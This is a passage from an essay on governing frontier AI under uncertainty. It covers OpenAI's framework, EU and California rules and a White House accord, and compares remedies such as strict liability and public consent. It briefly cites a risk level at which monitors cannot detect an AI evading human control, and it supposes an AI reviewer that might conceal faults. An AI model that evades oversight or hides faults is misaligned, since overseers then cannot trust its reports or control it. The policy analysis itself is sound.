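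OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This supports accountability, because critics can later compare the reasons with what happened. The company also assumes a model has reached a dangerous level of capability if it cannot rule this out, which is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. But it decides whether a model has reached that level by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and no clause requires whoever makes or approves the judgement to understand the evidence.

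The omission matters most at the highest of OpenAI's three levels of risk from loss of control, where people who monitor the model and its written reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". The framework forbids deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but someone still has to judge that risk when one of the main sources of evidence has become unreliable.

The EU's code of practice asks developers to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company, and to give the people responsible enough resources, including access to information and knowledge. It does not ask anyone to check what those people understand. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring understanding. Its rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, will require providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can properly understand what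 the systems can and cannot do. This would help the people who operate a system, but the Act does not require the same understanding of the executive who approves a frontier model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who misunderstood the evidence might therefore mislead the public without breaking this rule if the misunderstanding was reasonable, which it is more likely to be if nobody else understood the evidence either.

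Six technology companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Centro also had auditors and a board, and all of them approved the same mistake. The accord is voluntary, and the commitments the article describes do not include a test of what the signatories or committee members understand.

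One reason for the omission may be that a strict requirement could amount to a ban. If executives could sign only after understanding all the evidence, and nobody could understand some of it, no honest executive could sign. A milder rule could require executives to say which parts of the evidence they understand, which parts they rely on someone else to understand, and which parts nobody understands.

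### Comparing the remedies

The milder rule is one of several ways to deal with a decision that nobody fully understands. The table compares how each one affects responsibility, accountability and legitimacy.

| Remedy | Responsibility | Accountability | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare what nobody understands | Shows which risks the signatory knowingly took | Gives critics something specific to question | Helps if the people affected can see it and respond |
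| Strict liability | Provides payment without deciding who is to blame | Adds little, since victims need not ask for reasons | Adds nothing |
| Reversible steps | Gives people more control over the outcome | Sets dates when someone must justify continuing | Allows time to consult those affected |
| Public consent | Does not remove blame for carelessness | Helps if the public can withdraw consent | Serves it directly |
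| Refusal to deploy | Avoids blame for harm from the model, but not for benefits lost | Rests on reasons that people can understand | Depends on who has the right to refuse |

The register of what a decision-maker does not understand could serve as a public declaration. Barrett and colleagues say that the register distinguishes harmless ignorance from negligence, because the decision-maker has to record whether her decision depends on each gap. But a developer could use the declaration as a disclaimer by listing 200 things that nobody understands, selling the model anyway and telling its customers after an accident that it had warned them. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the developer to give a reason for proceeding despite each gap that the decision depends on, and by refusing to let the declaration shift blame to the customer.

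Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Many countries apply this rule to nuclear power plants and require their operators to have insurance. The rule suits opaque AI models because victims do not have to prove that somebody should have understood the safety evidence. For the same reason, a strict liability case may reveal less about what went wrong than a negligence case, in which the court would examine what managers knew and why they made the decision.

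Strict liability also gives a company less incentive to prevent harm when the damage could exceed what it can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but a developer that could pay no more than $50 billion would expect to lose only $50 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers would have to estimate the risk from the same evidence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating liability as a complete solution, because new legal rules do not ensure that designers and users feel responsible for preventing harm.

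The plant could adopt the model in reversible steps. It could run the model alongside its engineers for three months, then let it review only software that does not affect pressure. Each further extension would require a new decision, and if nobody renewed the approval, the plant would automatically return to the old procedure. These steps would limit the harm from a mistake and produce evidence people can understand.

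They work only if people notice the harm in time and can still go back. After two years, the engineers who used to review the software may have left, so the company would have to keep other staff practiced at reviewing it. Some decisions cannot be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and the plant cannot undo a fatal gas leak.

**Public consent.** People can consent to a risk that nobody fully understands. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug do so when researchers tell them that not all the possible effects are known. The plant could ask its neighbours whether they would accept an AI reviewer that finds more faults than the engineers do but might conceal some. If it asked them to accept a reviewer that "does not conceal faults", their consent would mean little, because the company had not shown this to be true.

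A volunteer in a trial decides for herself and can leave. A vote among the plant's neighbours would also bind those who voted no, so they would need the usual protections for minorities, such as compensation and a right to appeal. Consent to a frontier model is even harder to obtain, because a catastrophe could affect people in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. A national parliament can authorise risks for its own citizens, but no existing body can do so for everyone a model might harm.

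**Refusing to deploy.** The manager can fully understand her reason for refusing, which is that nobody knows what the score means and a mistake could kill people. But if the model would have found faults that her engineers miss, she has to answer for the accidents it might have prevented. Matthias thought most citizens would not accept giving up learning machines, though he offered no evidence. Refusing also rarely means giving them up altogether, since the manager could still use the model alongside her engineers' full review.

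She can refuse only for her own plant, and a developer that refuses to release a model cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar one. A government can refuse for everyone in its territory. Because its refusal would also deprive people of the model's benefits, it would owe them an explanation of the danger that they could understand and challenge.
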